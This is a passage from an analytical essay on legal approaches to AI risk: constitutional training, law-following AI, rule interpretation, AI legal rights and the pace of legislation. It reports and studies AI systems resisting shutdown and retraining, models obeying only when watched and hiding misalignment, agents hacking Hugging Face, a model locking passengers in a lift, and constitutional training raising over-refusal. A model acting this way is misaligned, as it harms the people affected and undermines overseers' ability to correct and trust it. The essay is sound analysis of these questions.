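He and colleagues compare drafting the principles to legislating, judging to a court's work, and adjusting the weights to enforcement. Unlike a legal system, though, this process has no appeal court to correct a judge model that interprets a principle oddly, and the drafters leave no record of their intentions for the model to consult.

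The documents have changed a good deal since 2022. Claude's first published constitution, from 2023, borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) observes that it gave little guidance on what to do when its principles conflicted, and that the January 2026 constitution is meant to provide this guidance. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules in a "chain of command" and requires models to comply with applicable law. Some systems also retrieve such rules and reason about them before answering, so they do not rely only on what they learned in training.

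Outsiders know much less about how the companies use these documents to train the models they sell. Kolt and colleagues complain that the details are not public. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on a developer's own claim that its constitution governs a particular product.

### Whether the training works, and whether it lasts

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) isolate the effect of a constitution's content. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 write roughly 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution. Some were conversations in which an assistant gave advice on a difficult problem, and others were stories about an AI character. The model then wrote a matching set based on a handbook about careful work that contained nothing about values. On each set, Lowet and Kurzeja trained an adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights.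 They then subtracted the handbook adapter from the constitution adapter to remove whatever the two had in common.

Neither set contained harmful requests or jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The constitution adapter still increased the share of jailbreaks that a model withstood. For attacks spread over several messages, that share rose by about 15 percentage points, and by about 30 when the handbook was subtracted. In other tests, the model had simulated access to email and could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. Both versions of the adapter almost eliminated these leaks.

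The handbook adapter made the model easier to jailbreak, so extra training on well-behaved examples can't explain the improvement. The constitution's content must have mattered. But at normal strength, the subtracted adapters also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and made it somewhat worse at coding and using software tools.

This is good evidence about small models. The main results come from a model with four billion parameters, and the largest model tested had eight billion. The effects were somewhat smaller and less consistent in three other model families. The evidence is also not independent of Anthropic. Lowet belongs to its fellowship programme, and its models wrote the training documents and graded the jailbreak and misalignment tests. Lowet and Kurzeja chose Opus 5 to write the documents because it was the company's "most aligned"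 model at the time, by Anthropic's own assessment.

The effect of an adapter lasts through a long conversation. Lowet and Kurzeja inserted long passages from old books between the safety instructions in a model's prompt and an attack. The instructions became less effective as the passages grew, until the model did worse than with no instructions. The adapters, which act on every word the model processes, kept working.

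It is less clear whether constitutional training survives later training. Lowet and Kurzeja fitted their adapters to an unfinished model, and the adapters still worked when attached to the finished one. But they attached the adapters after the later training, so they did not test whether the adapters' effects would survive it. On that question, they only cite Kutasov and colleagues (2026), who found some persistence.

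An operator who can increase an adapter's strength during a suspicious conversation can also reduce it to zero. A statute that relied on adapters to constrain a model would therefore have to control who can adjust them, and it would offer little protection once a thief had the weights.

### From a company's values to the law

A developer could use the same methods to train a model on statutes and court decisions instead of rules written by a company. The idea of rule-bound machines is older than the technology. Isaac Asimov published his fictional Three Laws of Robotics in 1942. Johnston (2023) argues in *A Case for AI Safety via Law* that such short, fixed lists are bound to fail, and that AI systems should instead follow the whole body of law as legislatures and courts update it.

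O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can read and reason about laws as written, so programmers no longer have to translate each law into code, as legal scholars long assumed they would. In their proposal for law-following AI, an agent is loyal to its user but refuses to break the law on the user's behalf. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its user more harm than good.

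They would have the agent start with the core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, rather than obey every law perfectly. Because the law is often uncertain, the agent might sometimes take an action that turns out to be illegal. Their case is strongest for AI agents in government, where liability does little to deter abuse because legal immunity often protects officials from damages claims. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, but AI agents that follow orders regardless of the law would carry them out.

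O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights or making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a legal precedent for this combination in Spain. Because penalties would not deter the agents themselves, O'Keefe and colleagues rely on engineers to design agents that comply and on the law to put pressure on people. Anyone who wanted to use an agent in government, for example, might first have to show that it follows the law. Technical barriers could also prevent agents that would break the law for their users from running on large computing systems.

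The *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls law-following AI systems "plausibly desirable". The caution is appropriate because Kolt and colleagues report that developers do not generally design today's systems to comply with the law. In one experiment they cite, a model engaged in insider trading.

### Three ways to use law

Kolt and colleagues, who include O'Keefe, describe a wider field that they call legal alignment. It uses law in three ways.

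The law can supply the content of an AI system's rules, so that the system follows the rules that would bind a human doing the same job. For instance, a coding agent that builds a website would check the licence on every picture it used. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already take a small step in this direction. They cover, among other risks, a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

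Kolt and colleagues would train AI systems to use legal reasoning to interpret vague rules, even when the rules come from a company rather than a legislature. Suppose a user asks an agent to work out who owns some anonymous social media accounts, using only public information, and the agent's only relevant instruction is "respect privacy". A judge interpreting that phrase would look at earlier cases and consider what the rule was for, and the agent would be trained to do the same.

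The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, could serve as a model for designing AI agents. It limits their authority, restricts how they delegate and sometimes requires them to check before acting. Sebastian Heyneman's AI agent committed him to a sponsorship in Davos that he could not afford. An agent built on this model would have asked him first.

Following the law's content is the most ambitious of these, and it can lead a system both to allow what it should refuse and to refuse what it should allow. For example, a small American company might ask its coding agent to retrain a downloaded model to keep working when someone tries to switch it off, because interruptions are expensive. The request is plausibly lawful, since the company owns the computers and is far below the thresholds in the state laws. But it would produce a system that resists shutdown, which is one of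 the main concerns in the argument about loss of control.

Suppose a village museum asks an AI agent to put a 1950s photograph on its website, and nobody can trace the photographer. If the picture is still in copyright and no exception applies, publishing it is unlawful but unlikely to harm anyone.

| | Retrain a model to resist shutdown | Publish the untraceable photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that only follows its user | Does it | Does it |
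| Law-following agent | Does it, unless a statute forbids it | Refuses or looks for a licence, unless copyright is outside the laws it must follow |
| Agent trained on a developer's values | Refuses if its constitution protects human control | Probably does it, unless its constitution also requires obedience to the law |

The museum's loss is tolerable, and O'Keefe and colleagues could avoid it by leaving minor copyright rules out of the agent's duties. The shutdown request is more worrying, because the most dangerous things people could do with advanced AI may be too new for any law to forbid. Kolt and colleagues accept that the law is only a minimum standard for good behaviour. A sensible developer would combine the two approaches, so that the agent refused anything forbidden by either the law or its constitution.

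### One rule, different verdicts

Training on a rule also requires a person or a model to decide what the rule means. To test how much the method of interpretation matters, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Claude's 2023 constitution and asked five openly available models whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed in more than 85%.

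He and colleagues then took the five most disputed rules and told the models to interpret them using one of 12 methods, adapted from those that American judges apply to statutes. Narrow methods stay close to a rule's wording, as textualist judges do, while broad ones follow its purpose. Across 5,000 conversations, the models generally agreed more when they all used the same method, though some methods helped with one rule and not with another. Changing the method could also reverse a model's verdict on the same answer under the same rule.

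Without instructions, all five models tended to read rules broadly, especially a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity. A broad reading of such a rule could permit almost anything that a system classed as protecting people.

The experiment measured verdicts, not the conduct of a model trained on them. But Constitutional AI uses such verdicts as training data, so if a developer does not specify a method of interpretation, the judge model's tendencies probably determine part of what the constitution means.

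Redrafting a rule can also reduce disagreement. He and colleagues had one model judge each conversation 12 times, once with each method, and scored the disagreement from 0 (all judgments agreed) to 1 (an even split). The rule "minimize overall threats to humanity" scored 0.413, roughly what one dissenting judgment in every conversation would produce. After an AI system rewrote the rule as "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", the score fell to 0.033, equivalent to one dissenting judgment in about every 12 conversations.

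However, people can agree on a reading that is wrong. Another rule originally required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, and the revision required only that they not "promote or condone" it. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a lawyer would see one, because the revised rule allows a model to say nothing against torture.

### Does obedience presuppose alignment?

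The main objection to law-following AI is that it assumes part of what it is supposed to provide. An agent is law-following only if it obeys a rule even when breaking it would serve its goal and nobody would notice. Engineers who could guarantee that could presumably also train a system to accept correction and shutdown, which would remove most of the danger from misalignment even if the system knew no criminal law.

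O'Keefe and colleagues largely accept the technical point. They expect that agents may break the law even when their developers sincerely want them not to, because current training methods do not strongly guarantee that a model will follow any set of rules. The Hugging Face attack illustrates this, because OpenAI had already trained its models not to behave that way. Adding the hacking statute to the training data probably would not have changed the outcome.

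O'Keefe first set out the idea in a series of posts in 2022. In the comments on *Law-Following AI 1*, one reader argued that if a law is obviously good in every circumstance, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. The reply was that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it and pursue their own objectives. That is probably true, but it does not address whether engineers can build either kind of agent.

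A better reply is that the law helps developers choose an alignment target, even if it cannot ensure that a system meets it. Anyone can read a statute. In a democracy, elected legislators passed it, and courts have worked out what it means in many disputed cases. A company's values have no such standing. In 2024, Google's Gemini depicted German soldiers from 1943 as racially diverse, and critics accused the company of building its employees' politics into its products. A company whose agent refuses a request because a statute forbids it is less open to that charge.

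Compliance with the law can also be easier to check than compliance with "human values". An investigator with good logs can establish whether an agent entered a computer without permission, but not whether it acted solely for humanity's benefit, and the models in the interpretation experiment rarely agreed about the latter. Only precise laws have this advantage, since a duty to take reasonable care is about as vague as an instruction to minimise harm. He and colleagues also tested a company's principles, so their results do not show that models would agree more about statutes.

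Training an AI system to meet a standard is somewhat easier when compliance is easier to check, because graders make fewer mistakes and testers can recognise a failure. It may also help that obeying the law requires less than full alignment. The best argument for law-following AI as protection against misalignment is that an agent with the wrong goal could do far less damage if it reliably refused to hack, steal, defraud or kill, since an AI system would probably have to do several of these things to overpower humanity.

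It still depends on the prohibition surviving the same faulty training that produced the wrong goal, and on the agent obeying it very reliably. An agent that respects the ban on hacking in 99.9% of the cases in which hacking would help it will still break in 1,000 times in a million such cases. A catastrophe might require only one success, so a compliance rate that would be excellent in ordinary policing may be too low here. Copies of a model are also likely to share its faults, so many of them could fail at once, as about 700 agents did in July.

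The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that law-following AI can substitute for solving alignment. It is much weaker against the argument O'Keefe and colleagues make, which they say does not depend on fears of extinction. Their proposal is most useful if engineers learn to make agents do what users want and some of those users are criminals or tyrants. An agent that simply obeyed such users would be dangerous, and a legal limit would restrict what they could make it do.

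### Loopholes and overzealous readings

An agent that follows the law might follow only its wording. In the early 1980s, a program called Eurisko won a naval war game two years running, partly by spending its budget on a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships, which the rules allowed but human players had not thought to build. Johnston quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who describes a general view that interacting rules could leave undetectable loopholes, with devastating consequences.

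Human lawyers also exploit loopholes, but their speed and fees limit how often they do it. A capable AI system could search all of tax, company and securities law for unnoticed gaps, and thousands of copies could exploit one before a legislature met to close it. Laws also rely on human limits. A trading pattern that is harmless when one person follows it might disrupt a market if a million AI agents followed it.

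Kolt and colleagues suggest training systems to respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. They draw on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who held that people take an "internal point of view" toward a rule when they accept it as a standard for their conduct, rather than obeying only to avoid punishment. They also propose using law-abiding systems to find loopholes so that legislators can close them before they are exploited.

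Interpreting rules by their purpose can also be dangerous. He and his colleagues put GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in charge of an imaginary lift and told it to follow Asimov's laws, the first of which forbids a robot to let people come to harm. A passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a strict lockdown. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, the model shut the doors and locked them in for their own safety. It let them out only after being told that some time had passed.

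Reading a rule narrowly leaves loopholes, while reading it broadly gives the system more of the discretion that the rules were meant to limit. Human courts manage the same tension through appeals and precedent. For AI, a partial solution is to read prohibitions on the system's own conduct broadly and grants of power narrowly. A rule against unauthorised access would then cover a new way of getting in, but a duty to protect people would not permit the system to lock them in a lift.

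### Whose law, and what if it is unjust?

An agent may also be subject to several legal systems at once. For example, a German company might run an agent on servers in Virginia for a customer in India, and the agent might send messages to people in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues list the places whose law might apply, including the locations of the developer, the user, the servers and the people affected. They suggest that the agent could use location data, contracts and a regularly updated library of national laws to work out which law applies. But a user could fake a location or choose to operate from the country with the weakest rules.

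Conflicts between countries' laws matter more for privacy or copyright than for catastrophic risk. Almost every country forbids murder, theft and fraud, so an AI system could follow those prohibitions everywhere without deciding which country's law applies. The laws no longer agree when a state authorises its own agents to do abroad what it forbids at home.

Unjust laws create a deeper problem. Kolt and colleagues insist that a well-aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. But a system that decides for itself which laws to obey is relying on values again, which reduces the advantage of using law as a public, legitimate target. Kolt and colleagues suggest international human rights as a possible standard for such cases. That would help, though these rights are broadly worded and would need much interpretation.

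The problem is smaller for an agent whose only legal duty is to refuse certain acts. Most laws forbid things, so an agent can usually refuse to help with a lawful atrocity without breaking the law. The problem remains for agents that work for governments, because officials often have a duty to act. It also remains for users with good reason to break a minor rule, such as someone who needs to speed to a hospital but is in a self-driving car that never exceeds the limit. Kolt and colleagues warn that systems that never resist a law could remove a safety valve that human societies depend on.

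A law-following agent is also only as good as the process that makes its laws, and that process could change if AI systems came to influence legislation.

### Obedience for show

The hardest failure to detect is an agent that obeys only while somebody may be watching. Suppose a henchman could gain its user $1 million by breaking the law, but would lose its user $10 million if caught. If it simply compares the expected gain with the expected loss, it breaks the law whenever it thinks the chance of being caught is below about 9%. During a test, it assumes that the testers can see everything, so it behaves like an agent that would never break the law. Testers can tell the two apart only if the agent believes it is unobserved.

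Models can often tell when they are being tested, and Lowet and Kurzeja accept that this might affect their own misalignment tests. Kolt and colleagues cite studies in which models also concealed their misalignment. If an agent had to be proven to follow the law before a government could use it, testing would therefore catch a system that breaks the law carelessly, but could approve one that breaks it only when it isn't being tested.

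Developers can produce false compliance without meaning to. If a company trains a model until it scores well on a test of legal behaviour, the model may learn to avoid the violations that the test detects and continue to commit the others. Kolt and colleagues recommend independent testing, deliberate attempts to provoke violations that standard tests miss, monitoring of systems in use and incident reporting. They also say that designing an AI system to obey the law should not release its developer or user from liability when the system causes harm.

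## Could legal rights for AI systems reduce the risk of conflict?

Training may fail to make an AI system obey the law or share human goals, and people would then have to live with a capable system that pursues something else. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that the law should let such a system make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong it, much as companies can. These rights are meant to protect humans, since a system that can trade for what it needs has less reason to fight for it.

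Salib and Goldstein do not consider legal rights for AI systems the ideal policy. In a 2024 draft of the article, they agree with scholars who would delay powerful AI agents until someone can make them reliably safe, but they doubt that governments will enforce such a delay worldwide.

### Why each side would attack

Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property, and the developer may switch it off or retrain it. The developer has good reason to do so if the system is even partly misaligned. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. But instrumental convergence implies that a misaligned system has reason to resist being switched off or retrained. Its resistance gives people, including governments, a stronger reason to stop it quickly and permanently. Salib and Goldstein conclude that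 existing law makes a catastrophe more likely.

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. People and the AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. An attack is any attempt to defeat the other side permanently, so it includes an ordinary shutdown as well as a cyberattack or the use of a biological weapon. The payoffs in their draft represent how well each side can expect to achieve its goals.

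| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and the same is true for people because the payoffs are symmetrical. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back.

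The prisoner's dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. That order depends on several assumptions, including that a winner gains resources the loser would have used, that war destroys some of those resources, and that it is better to strike than to be struck. If peace were worth 6,000 to each side, for instance, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, and the dilemma would disappear. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. That makes it a good test of a remedy, but it does not show that people and AI would face one.

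The argument also applies only to misaligned systems that Salib and Goldstein call moderately powerful, which have a real chance of escaping human control but would still run a risk by fighting. By contrast, OpenAI could decommission the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and no wider conflict followed.

### Why a promise or a right against shutdown would do less

The AI would have little reason to believe a promise to leave it alone, because once it had relied on the promise, people could raise their payoff from 3,000 to 5,000 by breaking it. A formal peace contract would be no better, because the losing side might have no court left in which to sue. Threatening punishment would not deter an AI that already expects a permanent shutdown, because it has nothing more to lose.

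A legal right not to be shut down or retrained would do a little more. People could still make the AI work for them, but they would face a penalty for destroying it. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an AI that obeys under these terms gets a payoff of 1,500 and the people who exploit it get 3,500. Obeying is then better for the AI than a mutual attack, which would give it 1,000. People also prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000.

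This peace is fragile. In the original game, people got 5,000 by defeating an AI that did not resist, so they still have a motive to ignore the right, and the AI has reason to expect that they will. There may also be too little value to satisfy both sides, because the right transfers value from people to the AI without creating any. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation to leaving it alone. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that amount could satisfy both.

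Treating the AI more generously could also be dangerous. If people stopped exploiting it, the AI could get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking them and only 3,000 by remaining peaceful.

### How trade changes the payoffs

Trade can make both humans and AIs better off. Suppose an AI needs computing time and can design a vaccine. Without an enforceable contract, whichever side delivers first may get nothing in return, so the deal may never happen. If a court can make a side that breaks the contract pay, either side can safely go first. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue for wrongs stops people from getting better terms by threatening to damage it.

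In the model, each side gains 3 from a completed sale, which is tiny compared with the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack. But an attack ends all trade, whereas sales can continue for years. After 1,667 sales, each side has gained 5,001. Salib and Goldstein's final table therefore looks like this:

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
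| **AI trades** | AI 0, people 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best by trading if the other trades and attacking if the other attacks, so they could still go to war just because one fears an attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains from trade will be large enough to make peace the stable choice.

Given the payoffs in the table, trade has to be worth a good deal more than a successful attack. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a side should trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure the other will too. If trade is worth 6,000, a 50% chance is enough, and at 15,000, about 9% is enough.

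Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But both studies concern human groups that could not easily wipe each other out, and even between people trade does not always prevent war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

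The proposal depends on the AI valuing something it can buy, both sides expecting to keep gaining from trade, neither side being able to win a war with little loss, and courts being able to enforce bargains against both.

### Does the AI want anything it can buy?

Many goals would meet this condition. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only aim is to discover prime numbers. It would always have a use for more computing power, which people now own. Instrumental convergence supports their argument, because a system that needs resources has a reason to trade for them.

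Trade cannot satisfy some goals an AI might have. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have wanted to know how OpenAI was scoring their test, and OpenAI could not have sold them that information without ruining the test. Other goals may have no limit. An AI that sought to use all available energy could buy some of it, but people would not sell the share they needed to stay alive.

It may also be unclear who the buyer is. A company keeps its legal identity when its staff change, but an AI system can run as thousands of copies. If one of the agents in OpenAI's test had signed a contract, a court would have had to decide whether it also bound the other agents or a retrained version of the model. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to copy themselves freely, partly because large numbers of cooperating copies could upset the balance between AI and people.

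### Will people remain worth trading with?

In Salib and Goldstein's model, trade must remain valuable in the future to deter an attack, however much each side has already gained. They give an attacker the total payoff shown in the table no matter how many sales came before, as if it would forfeit its earnings. A real AI might keep them. If it had completed 10,000 sales but expected only 100 more, it would lose 300 in trade by attacking and could gain 5,000.

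Suppose trade has a fixed chance of ending after each sale, perhaps because the AI no longer needs anything from people. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the AI can expect future trade worth about 30,000. If it is 1 in 1,000, future trade is worth about 3,000, and the AI does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (giving less weight to later gains) because they think it would generally just increase the number of sales needed. But if the AI discounts the future steeply enough, no number of sales will make trading better than attacking.

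Much therefore depends on what people can offer. At first they would own resources the AI wants, but they can sell those only once. After that, their labour would have to be worth buying. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems eventually to outperform people at every task the systems value, but argue that people might still find work through comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour might complete her tax return in half an hour, but she would still pay a slower accountant $300 to do it, because doing it herself would lose her $500 in fees. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip for its main goal.

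Whether legal rights would reduce the risk of conflict depends on which resource the AI lacks. People need energy to live, but not advanced chips. If the AI is short of energy, supporting a human worker may take more energy than the work is worth to it. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have reason to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They reply that a more powerful AI might remove the shortage, for example by building fusion reactors.

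An AI with more energy might use it to run more machines and then need land, metals or cooling water, some of which people also need. Comparative advantage also does not guarantee that people will earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, but farmers stopped keeping most of them because the work was no longer worth the feed. Unlike horses, people would at first own almost everything, but that would protect them only while the AI could not take their property by force.

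### What if one side could win cheaply?

War between people usually destroys resources, so both sides can gain by bargaining instead. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40% on average, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

The bargain is much worse for people if the AI is stronger. Suppose it has a 99% chance of winning a war that destroys 1% of resources. It would expect to get about 98% of resources by fighting, so it would accept peace only if people kept less than 2%, unless they could offer valuable trade. Such a peace might spare lives, but it could still be an existential catastrophe if it left humanity permanently powerless.

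Salib and Goldstein concede that rights make no difference to a system that can defeat people with almost no losses and needs nothing from them. They reply that such a system would have to be extraordinarily powerful, with weapons that killed people but spared useful resources, and that worked too quickly for anyone to destroy those resources in retaliation. This is a fair answer to claims that any superhuman system would attack at once. But an AI could still have reason to attack if it expected to lose less by fighting than it would gain from future trade, and those gains may be falling.

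The transition is also dangerous because people who expect an AI to become much stronger have reason to attack while they can still win. Scholars of war call this pattern the Thucydides trap. Salib and Goldstein use it as an objection to the right against shutdown, and they think trade avoids the trap because it benefits both sides. But trade avoids it only if the AI will stay peaceful once it can win with few losses, and they accept that it may not.

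They therefore suggest ways for people to ensure that an AI would still lose a lot by attacking. One is an "off switch" that would shut down every copy of a dangerous system. It could deter an attack even if it worked only some of the time, but it would also make it easier for people to attack first, which gives the AI a reason to disable it. Another is a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if people were about to lose. This seems better, because it would hurt the AI more than people and do less to help people strike first.

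### Could courts bind both sides?

A contract is useful to an AI only if judges will enforce it against people, even when the public fears AI or the defendant is a powerful company. Past cases give some reason to doubt that they will. Salib and Goldstein themselves mention Edward I, who expelled the Jews from England when his loans from them fell due. But they also point out that foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote often have secure contracts and property, because a government that seized their wealth would lose the benefits of trade.

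Foreign companies, however, can often appeal to their own governments or take their business elsewhere. An AI might have neither option, much like the English Crown's lenders before Parliament gained control over public money. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should have political rights, but if AI systems' contracts would be insecure without them, private law rights may not be enough for the proposal to work.

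Courts also need to be able to enforce judgments against the AI. They can take money from its bank account if it breaks a contract, but it might hide the money or move to servers that nobody can find. It could also have too little money to pay damages, in which case its victims would need a claim against the developer. Salib and Goldstein would require AI systems to report how they use computing power, cooperate with monitoring and hand over copies of their weights. These duties would help with a system that mostly follows the rules, but a system planning an attack would have the strongest reason to evade them.

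Giving an AI the right to sue for damage could also conflict with the kill-switch bills before Congress. A statute could let officials stop a dangerous system immediately and give it a hearing afterwards. That would protect the public, but the more freely officials could use this power, the less the AI could rely on its rights.

### Would property make AI more dangerous?

The most obvious objection is that an AI could spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or improvements to itself. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) call this a serious concern. They reply that trade should keep the AI peaceful for as long as people have a comparative advantage in something. They add that property gives the AI something to lose, so the law can punish it for buying weapons or improving itself without permission. Their draft proposes basing penalties on how far a violation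 moved the AI towards being ungovernable, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

They also argue that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst, rights would usually only delay the war. They accept an important exception, since an AI that people might have defeated could use the delay to become unbeatable.

Whether granting rights is worth the risk depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose that war is certain without rights, and that people have a 50% chance of winning it. If rights keep the peace unless the AI becomes unbeatable and attacks, they help as long as the chance of such an attack is below 50%. Now suppose the chance of war without rights is only 30%, because people may contain the AI or it may never attack. With the same odds of winning a war, the chance of defeat without rights is 15%, so rights help only if the chance of an attack by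 an unbeatable AI is below 15%. The case for rights is therefore much weaker if conflict is not the default.

Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late, because an early grant would show that people intend to cooperate. They think it would do little harm, since people could still control weak systems. They argue that a system that needed only money to become dangerous was probably not weak in the first place. That may be true by their definition, but it does not help an official who has to classify the system beforehand. They also admit that it will be hard to tell when moderately powerful systems are about to arrive.

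They also expect people could take the rights back after a frightening attack. This makes granting rights early less risky for people, but it also weakens the reassurance the rights are meant to give the AI. A system that knows people will revoke its rights when they are afraid has reason to prepare for that moment. A law could limit the problem by allowing a system's rights to be revoked only after a court found that it had broken specific rules, though a frightened legislature could repeal that limit too.

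Developers would probably oppose the law, because a model that could refuse work and keep its earnings would be worth less to them. This lower value might improve safety by making it less profitable to build agents whose goals nobody can control. In the 2026 version of the article, Salib and Goldstein accept that private-law rights are "not a panacea" and that conflict could still arise in many ways.

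### Rights for safety and rights for the AI's own sake

The argument for these rights depends on how AI systems respond to incentives, not on whether they are conscious or deserve anything. The law also lets companies own property and sue people, and few would say that this is because companies have feelings.

A separate argument for AI rights is that some AI systems may come to have experiences or interests that matter morally. People might then owe them protection even if it did nothing for human safety. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI welfare may eventually matter, but they think it is a poor basis for legislation now, because philosophers disagree about which beings matter morally, scientists disagree about what produces consciousness, and decades of campaigning have not ended factory farming. They suggest that people who care about AI welfare should support rights based on safety,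 because these would also give AI systems some freedom and protection.

Granting AI systems rights to protect humans can lead to different laws than granting them rights for the systems' own welfare. Salib and Goldstein would withhold broad rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement, because each could make AI systems harder to control. Someone concerned with AI welfare might object if the systems had an interest in those things. The safety proposal would also do little for a weak system that could suffer but could not use a contract. A powerful system could lose its rights as soon as those rights stopped protecting people.

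## Is law too slow for this risk?

Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AI systems rights too early than too late, but a legislature would first have to pass the law, and AI may change a great deal while legislators deliberate. Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which lawyers call the pacing problem.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a related difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, its course is hard to change because businesses and habits depend on the technology. Governments could easily have restricted the first cars, for example, but few people foresaw how many people they would kill. By the time the deaths were obvious, whole suburbs depended on driving.

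With most technologies, legislators can learn from a failure and write a better rule. Mark and Scher point out that the US Congress tightened banking rules in the Dodd-Frank Act only after unemployment peaked at 10% in the recession that followed the financial crisis. The American programme to produce COVID-19 vaccines began two months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Both responses came late, but they could still help because society had survived the initial harm.

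Irreversible harm makes both problems worse. Even a good law would achieve nothing if it passed after humans had permanently lost control of AI. If no smaller accident comes first, the catastrophe itself may be the only conclusive evidence of the danger. If lawmakers waited for that evidence, controlling AI would by then be impossible rather than just expensive.

### The European timetable

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a comprehensive statute can take. The table gives the dates on which the Act's main duties start to apply, because European laws often enter into force well before regulators can enforce them (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

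| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the Act |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring apply |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes postponing the duties on high-risk systems |
| June 2026 | Parliament and Council adopt the postponement |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission gains the power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
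| 2 December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems apply, 16 months later than planned |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI built into products apply, a year later than planned |

It therefore took more than five years from the proposal until a regulator could fine a frontier developer. The regulator gained that power about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

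The technology also changed while the politicians negotiated. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added the chapter on general-purpose models. In this case the slow process let legislators add the rules that matter most for loss of control, whereas a faster legislature might have passed the original text and had to start again.

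The postponement covers AI used in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, but the duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amending law also gave the EU's AI Office new powers to inspect companies and fine them for each day a breach continues.

The reason for the delay is more worrying. The Act left many details to technical standards. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that both the standards and the national authorities that would enforce them were late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the amendments only gave Brussels more time.

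### Two days to introduce a bill

American legislators reacted to the Hugging Face incident much faster. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July 2026, and on 23 July members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act built on a draft from June, which is one reason it was ready so soon.

Four months later, the Kill Switch Act was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. The FRONTIER Act had needed a substantial addition within four months of its introduction. Lori Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their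 successors with little human involvement.

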